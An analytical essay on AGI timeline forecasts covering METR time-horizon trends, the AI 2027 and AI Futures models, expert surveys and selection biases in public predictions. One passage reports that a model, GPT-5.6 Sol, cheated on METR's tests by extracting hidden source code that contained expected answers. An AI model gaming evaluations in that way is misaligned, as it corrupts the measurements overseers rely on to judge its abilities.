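Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, meaning it could complete software tasks of that length four times out of five. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times to reach it. That would take about 37 months at one doubling every four months, or about 65 months at one every seven. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in June 2029 or October 2031.

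| Doubling time | One work-month (167 hours) | One work-year (2,000 hours) | Three work-years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 | January 2030 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 | September 2032 |

Errors in the starting point have little effect on the forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but that would move every date in the four-month row by only about five months. The doubling time, which matters much more, shifted by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

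The choice of years to fit has a much larger effect. In METR's data, the trend since 2019 and the trend since 2024 give dates for the work-year that are more than three years apart. Seven years of data support the slower rate since 2019. The faster rate since 2024 fits recent models better but is based on fewer models.

So far, the faster 2024–2025 trend has predicted better than the long-run trend. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend to a 50% horizon of one work-month and got a central date of mid-2029. The 2024–2025 trend gave 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because it covered only seven frontier models. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, a four-month doubling time reaches one work-month in mid-2027. Some of the move to earlier dates therefore comes from updating the same calculation with new measurements.

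All of these dates are for software tasks. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster has to assume a threshold, as with loss, and judge how well success in software carries over to other work.

### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. Its inputs included the current horizon, the doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need and how much AI would speed up AI research along the way.

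The team also gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the team had little evidence for this choice and that very different curves fit the same data points.

The mathematics explains why the choice matters so much. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

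4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months.

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. From Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, it reaches a work-year in 25 months, compared with 37 on an ordinary exponential. If the best AI today could manage only 11-second tasks, a thousand times shorter, the ordinary exponential would take 40 months longer to reach a work-year, but the superexponential curve would take only ten months longer. The superexponential forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve, and much less on what today's AI can do.

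The modellers replied that some acceleration is likely in principle. Someone who can manage a six-month project probably needs few new skills for a year-long one, so later doublings may be easier. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that an AGI could have an infinite time horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. But this argument does not show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

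Lifland did not fully trust the model either. It predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. In August 2026 he wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

### Why the AI Futures Model moved

The group's later model, the AI Futures Model, projects effective compute from trends in hardware, human research and automation. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, and METR's trend determined how much effective compute that would take. As AI does more of the coding, algorithms improve faster, so effective compute approaches that level more quickly.

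Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in April 2026 after switching to METR's version 1.1 and adding measurements of three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes brought his median forward to mid-2028. Lifland settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months and moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030.

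A plain exponential gives a rough estimate of each change's contribution. Going from a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes to one of three years takes 60 months at the old doubling time and 44 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another six months. The full model is more complicated, but this estimate suggests that most of Kokotajlo's revision came from faster measured progress. The lower requirement was a judgement, since no measurement shows how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

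Kokotajlo and colleagues gave another reason: AI company researchers they respected kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was coming even sooner than the group expected. The group gave this limited weight and noted that many other researchers disagreed, but it is a direct example of other people's optimism influencing a forecast that also rests on data.

By August, the AI Futures Project had admitted that its time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend should accelerate. The group therefore added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

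The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed multiplier minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

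The weak point is the estimate of current uplift. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's own employees gave an average answer of 4 times, which Kokotajlo did not simply adopt. With his other numbers unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

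All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for each method and all of them fed into the same model. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have biased its choices, although it had mostly avoided looking at the results before making them.

The three forecasters' final estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still differed a great deal:

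| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In all three forecasts, an automated coder could come very soon, and the early ends are only five months apart. The late ends, which allow for setbacks, are forty years apart.

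The model failed an important test within three months. METR's study of Anthropic implied, on the group's reading, that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less trust than its precision suggests, because it comes from a few unusual runs of a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. When the group also required the runs to match a much smaller acceleration in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

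Mowshowitz warned that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change the predicted date, and METR's wide range is consistent with very different forecasts.

### Short tasks, messy jobs

METR's tasks resemble only part of a programmer's job. They come with clear instructions, one person can do them alone, and a computer can check the result. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's full eight-hour workday, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

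The human times also come from people new to each task. On a small set of real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a one-month horizon would correspond to about 9 to 33 hours of work for someone who knows the code. An automated coder that has to replace experienced staff may therefore need a much longer horizon than the task descriptions suggest.

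Kwa and colleagues tested whether AI improved more slowly on messier tasks. They rated each task's messiness by 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and a changing environment. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays a milestone without stopping progress towards it. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the test could not cover work that only a person can judge.

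Newer data from workplaces point to a slower trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. Four months is a short period, and the comparison largely leaves out Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But if the gap persists, it will be strong evidence that progress on tests overstates progress at work.

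METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiments to run takes similar judgement, so these weaknesses are directly relevant to forecasts in which AI soon takes over AI research.

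### Wide errors and the shape of the curve

The chart is least reliable at the long horizons that matter most to forecasters. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated.

In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, so forecasters cannot use them to replace Mythos Preview as a starting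 point.

Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the beginning of this easy range, so some of the apparent speed after 2023 may have come from crossing it. The easy range cannot explain all of the speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon more than five times as long, a doubling time of under four months.

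The hardest problem for any extrapolation is that growth may follow an S-curve, which at first looks like an exponential but later levels off. When an S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, an exponential fitted to its start is only 11% too high. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice the actual value. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so a single measurement might not distinguish the two curves even at the halfway point, when the S-curve has only one doubling left.

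METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing. It also points out that when an S-curve is fitted to the early part alone, tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it does not rule one out within the nine or so doublings between Mythos Preview and a work-year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on version 1.1, made a better case for a slowdown by giving a cause and a date. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because, as Ord also expected, the boost from reinforcement learning would fade as that training took up more of the computing budget. The post still gave a median of three years to AGI. Mythos Preview showed no slowdown in the spring of 2026, but the predicted period runs to the end of 2027.

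## What surveys and expert panels say

Surveys ask people directly for a date rather than extrapolating a trend. Most respondents have no AI company to promote, and their dates are usually much later than those of the AI Futures Project or Metaculus. But the same group can give answers decades apart when the wording of the question changes.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading publication venues. At first it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded to six venues and invited around 20,000 people.

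In the main question, respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. They are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. In a second question, they estimate when full automation of labour (FAOL) will arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

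| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in the first six years. The 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart then found that it had come 13 years closer in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of that jump might have come from AI Impacts adding four venues, which changed the population it surveyed. The next move, of five years, is harder to explain that way because the project used the same six venues again.

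AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 answers until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. When the researchers replied, no model on METR's chart had a 50% horizon much longer than an hour, but by May 2026 the longest was at least 16 hours. A newspaper that presents 2042 as AI researchers' current view is therefore reporting opinions given before almost all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

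These surveys help test whether incentives explain the earlier forecasts. AI Impacts pays respondents and reports their combined answers, so nobody raises money or becomes famous by giving an early date. Researchers still moved their dates 18 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. Better AI systems are an obvious reason, but AI also received much more publicity in that period, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

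### Who replies and who is missing

A 10% response rate is low, but about what one would expect from an email survey of this size. It would distort the forecast dates if people who replied had different expectations from those who did not. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

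The project also looked up details of people who had not replied in 2023. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Because they were underrepresented, the published date was slightly too late.

A bigger gap in the survey's coverage is among staff of the leading AI companies. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site that covered the latest survey, reports that they are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the six venues. These staff see new models first and have the most to gain from success.

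Even so, including the missing staff would probably not move the forecast from 2042 to 2030. Suppose they should have made up a tenth of the sample, none replied, and all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive within a decade. The combined forecast would then reach 50% when the actual respondents' forecast reached 44%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5. In the 2023 survey, the combined probability rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the missing staff would bring the date forward by about three years. Their opinions would make a much larger difference only if they counted for more than other people's.

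### Why every task comes before every job

The strangest result in the series is that FAOL is forecast to arrive later than HLMI, by 56 years in the 2024 survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. On a literal reading, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they think FAOL requires, but the survey's definition does not require it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines FAOL as the point when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than human workers, and it instructs respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

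AI Impacts assigns people to questions at random, so the group that answered the FAOL question should be no more cautious than the other. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap between their forecasts is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may contribute.

There are at least two plausible reasons. Researchers may associate "task" with something like a benchmark problem, and "occupation" with a surgeon or a teacher, including the responsibility and human contact the job involves. The order of the questions could also matter. Respondents reach FAOL after considering several specific jobs and naming one they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a hard case fresh in their minds.

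Whatever the cause, the framing of the question changes the forecast more than the forecast has changed between surveys. A journalist could accurately report that AI researchers expect machines to outperform humans at everything by 2042, or that they don't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2098. Articles usually lead with the earlier date, but there is no good reason to ignore the later one when judging what researchers believe.

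The gap narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, and both dates moved in the same direction in the last two surveys. The series is therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than of when AGI will arrive.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also asks the question in two ways. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to reach a given probability, such as 50%. Others estimate the probability that HLMI will exist within a given number of years. A person with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way.

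People give later forecasts when asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is by a given date than when asked when it will reach a given probability. In the 2016 survey, people asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, 30% within 40 years corresponds to 50% within about 78 years, which is almost twice the wait given by the first group.

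Perhaps people who are asked for a year take the arrival of HLMI for granted and think only about when, whereas being asked for a probability reminds them that it may not come at all. AI Impacts combines both formats in its headline date. Most public forecasts give only a year, because interviewers usually ask when AGI will arrive and rarely ask how likely it is by 2045. Comparing those forecasts with the survey makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is.

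### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points on a curve. To get a single forecast, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the probabilities across people for every year. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgement calls. Two invented examples show how much these choices can matter.

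Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within ten years and a 30% chance within 40, but doesn't say when she thinks it will reach 50%. That date has to come from a curve fitted to her two answers. A gamma distribution, which AI Impacts uses, reaches 50% after about 84 years if it passes through both points. A log-normal distribution fits her answers equally well but reaches 50% after about 104 years.

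Averaging has a similar effect. For example, three researchers might each think that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, but have medians that are 10, 20 and 150 years away.

| How to combine them | 50% date, counted from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Take the middle researcher's median | 2046 |
| Average the three probabilities for each year | about 2051 |
| Average the three medians | 2086 |

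AI Impacts uses the method in the second row, which is sensible because one extremely late forecast can't shift the result very far, as it does in the third row. But the combined date is not the view of a typical researcher. AI Impacts found that individual forecasts in 2023 varied enormously, so the choice of method also affects the result of the real survey.

Two surveys that use different methods may therefore give dates five or ten years apart even if their respondents hold the same opinions. This cannot explain why the date moved from 2060 to 2047, provided the method stayed the same.

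### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 ran a tournament where experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other, now surveys a standing panel, known as LEAP, every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as finding out what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect from AI, and why. The panel also includes superforecasters. Its public group began with around 1,400 especially engaged people (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

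The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the eighth wave of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey counts a commercially available system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour and still qualify.

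The cost condition is looser than the one for HLMI, which must be cheaper than people. The requirement about occupations is very strict. An AI that outperformed almost all lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short in one profession would not be AGI. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count either. A footnote in the same publication gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It is not obvious which definition would be met first.

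The institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they were also forecasting each other's opinions. The median expert said 80% and, if that happens, expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The condition is easy to lose when people quote the date. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

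| By | Chance if the panel ever agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts' overall median is around 2057 or 2058, not 2050. This is approximate because the figures are medians across many people rather than points on one person's curve. Still, the later date is the right one for comparing LEAP with an unconditional forecast, such as Alexander's 2034.

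Recognizing AGI could add a further delay, because a majority of the panel has to be convinced and people may argue for years about whether a system really outperforms professionals in every office job. The institute's question gives a clear way to settle the forecast, but the forecast is of when there will be a consensus about AGI, which could come well after the technology.

Panellists had raised their expectations of AI's importance to society since the first wave, in summer 2025. On a ten-level scale, experts raised their expectation for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs by almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The comparison includes only people who took part in both waves, so changes in membership did not cause the increase, but it was small for nine months of rapid progress.

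### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The panel's first wave shows how a headline can change the meaning of a survey result. The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The original summary, reproduced in *Introducing LEAP*, put the average expert's probability of this "rapid" scenario at 23%.

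A commenter on that post read the full report and objected that the summary misrepresented the answers. The experts had predicted what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress so far, not the probability that the scenario would happen. The institute corrected its wording. In the version Wladawsky-Berger quotes, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will make that choice.

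Two experts could both enter 23% for "rapid" progress and mean very different things. One could be almost certain that progress will be moderate but still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of a world so transformed that everyone would choose "rapid". And because panellists have to pick the closest of three descriptions, someone could choose "rapid" even if AI had cured no cancers.

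The wave 8 question also depends on what panellists will say, but it does not have this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore the probability of a definite event.

### Doubts about current methods

For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked instead how likely scaling up current approaches was to lead to AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely (AAAI, 2025). Sceptics have often cited the figure as evidence against short timelines.

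The AAAI survey result is weaker evidence about AGI timelines than it looks. AAAI did not ask respondents for a date, and a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect someone to have that idea soon. What counted as a current approach was also unclear. In early 2025, some respondents would have included reasoning models, while others would have been thinking of larger versions of GPT-4.

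In a small survey by the news site Cybernews, some researchers combined doubts about current methods with short timelines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the answers of 103 researchers, collected online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, a total of 66%. But 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery. At least 18% of the sample, or about 19 people, must therefore be in both groups, and they either expect that discovery within five years or think it has already happened.

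The median answer was three to five years, about two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' date. Cybernews used a definition that is much easier to meet: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including some it was not trained for. A researcher might understandably think that the models of October 2026 already meet this definition, but few would say that those models beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job.

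The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. Even if Cybernews had chosen the 103 people at random, the true share who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. The requirements for taking part were looser than those of AI Impacts, since contributing to a preprint was enough. The survey still suggests that, under a loose definition, researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

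### How much of the gap is disagreement

In mid-2026, the Metaculus median was November 2030. AI Impacts' latest HLMI date is more than 11 years later than that, and the LEAP experts' date is about 20 years later, or 27 if one allows for the chance that AGI is never developed.

The age of the answers could explain part of the difference for AI Impacts. Its HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months before December 2024. If it had kept moving at that pace for another 18 months, it would have reached about 2036 by mid-2026, closing more than half of the gap. But the Metaculus median moved only eight months earlier over those 18 months, so the researchers may not have changed their minds much. For LEAP, age explains almost nothing, because the panel answered within weeks or months of the Metaculus reading.

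Definitions matter more, though nobody knows by how much, because no survey has put the Metaculus and LEAP definitions to the same people. LEAP requires success in every office occupation, followed by majority agreement, which could easily add a decade. But respondents do not seem to treat definitions very carefully. HLMI is in most ways harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than human labour, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave it the earlier date. The gap between HLMI and FAOL also suggests that respondents are not careful about definitions. Since people's dates shift by decades for reasons that have little to do with the definition, we can't work out exactly what they would have said under another definition by correcting for the difference.

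This is also relevant to the claim that optimists have influenced forecasts. Many researchers probably have no settled date in mind and come up with one when asked. A widely read scenario or a confident colleague may influence them more than it would someone with a worked-out model.

LEAP's questions about METR's time horizon show disagreement more clearly, because everyone was forecasting the same published measurement. When the eighth wave opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. That is only 1.2 more doublings, which implies that each will take two and a half to three years from 2027 on. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037.

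If the horizon kept growing at the slower pace the experts expect, it would reach a work-year around 2050 or a few years later, close to their date for AGI. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow from eight hours to a work-year in less than five years. The panellists may not have done this arithmetic, and some may have doubted that METR could go on measuring such long tasks. But their answers suggest that a large part of the gap is real, because they expect progress to slow sharply within about a year and people with short timelines do not.

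## Who makes public predictions

Most of the AGI dates that reach the public come from people who volunteered them in a book, a talk or an interview, rather than from surveys, whose organisers choose whom to ask. A collection of volunteered dates can be too early even if everyone in it is honest, because people who speak differ systematically from those who stay silent (a selection effect). Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to say so and to find a journalist who will quote them.

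### Optimists choose the field

A person's view of AGI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as temperament. Among students who know equally little, those who think machines will soon match human intelligence have more reason to make a career of AI. They learn a great deal about it but probably keep some of their initial optimism. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the same sorting happens within the field, where the most optimistic researchers tend to work on AGI rather than narrower problems.

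Suppose 100 AI researchers are equally well informed and on average expect AGI in 2050. The ten most optimistic, who on average expect it in 2030, go to work on AGI. The other 90 then average about 2052. Surveying only the AGI specialists would give a date 20 years earlier than the whole group's average, even though the specialists know nothing that their colleagues don't. Surveying only the others would give a date about two years later than the group's average, a smaller difference because they make up most of the group.

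AI Impacts expects this bias in personal judgements, but not in explicit procedures that other people can check. The forecasting models built on METR's chart are between the two, because they depend partly on personal judgements.

### Early dates get into print

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates how unstated predictions skew the published ones, using ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is part of the world they are describing, while the other five have no reason to bring it up. The books will therefore contain five predictions, with a median in the 2020s, although the median of all ten authors' expectations is 2050.

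People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to say so. Someone who thinks it is ten years away will usually worry or hope more about it than someone who thinks it is a century away, and publishers prefer urgent books. People also like to say what they think others don't believe, but this favours very late dates as well as very early ones. AI Impacts knows of no strong reason why late dates in general would get more publicity.

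News coverage also narrows the range of experts the public hears from. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in each of Britain and the United States. Those with ties to industry made up 16% of the sample and received 64.8% of the mentions, but 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the experts had no mentions at all. Some journalists admitted to reusing quotes from other articles, so one person's forecast can appear in many articles and look like a widespread opinion.

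The study could not establish cause and effect. Companies' press offices may generate the coverage, or companies may hire academics who are already well known. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found a similar imbalance at the New York Times, where 67% of the people quoted in the AI coverage it examined worked in the commercial technology industry. Both counts show whose views readers are likely to see, but neither included predicted dates for AGI. The imbalance shifts the dates readers see earlier only if people in industry expect AGI sooner than other experts do.

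### The database of 95 predictions

The best-known collection of public predictions began at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

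Stuart Armstrong first reduced each statement to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If someone had predicted only a partial form of AI or only superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

The predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected commonly differed by fifty years, but they also clustered 15 to 25 years after they were made. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts, 21 out of 62, were 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictors may favor a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem relevant now but is probably too distant to embarrass them during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

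Since 2020, the wait for AGI implied by the Metaculus forecast has shrunk from decades to a few years, falling below the range where older predictions clustered. A habit of always predicting AGI in twenty years cannot explain this, because the predicted date would then move one year later every year.

The database is also small, and its 95 predictions are not a random sample. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality, by 2018. The 95 equal about 7% of that number.

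### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in reading the spreadsheet. If correct, it would have suggested that AI researchers' knowledge adds nothing to their forecasts.

The public version of the data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible labels. This label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who used a model or an argument got a different label. In all, 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts.

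Several people had therefore been counted as both experts and non-experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec counted as experts when they gave no reasons for their predictions and as non-experts when they did. These double entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, but other people were mislabeled too.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of work people did, using an edited version of the data:

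| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and half of the people outside all three fields put human-level AI at least 75 years away. But Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. Only 13 predictions came from AGI researchers, and seven of those (54%) fell in the 10-to-25-year range. If two of the seven had instead named a date more than 25 years away, the share would have been 38%.

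Armstrong's co-author, Sotala, accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). He explained that he had coded the data in one way and that a communication error had led to the misunderstanding. He noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. He still thought that AI experts were poor at predicting dates, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in a task like this one is very hard to develop. Experts improve when they get quick feedback on whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback on an AGI date.

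In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues still repeat the original claim that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, without mentioning the correction. The regrouped data show only that people closer to AGI research gave earlier dates, not that experts are more accurate.

### Predicting AGI within one's own lifetime

Some also suspect that people predict what they hope to live to see. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed a law that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology will fall within their own lifetimes. Later researchers tested a stronger version, that people put the date close to the end of their lives.

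Kelly named the law after Joel Garreau, a journalist, and Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In a 1993 talk, Maes had compared the dates people gave for uploading human minds into computers with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Brooks, the years matched for all of them. Maes did not keep the data. Kelly's own check gave a much weaker result, with about half of his predictors expecting superhuman AI before they died, even assuming they would live to 100.

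Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after.

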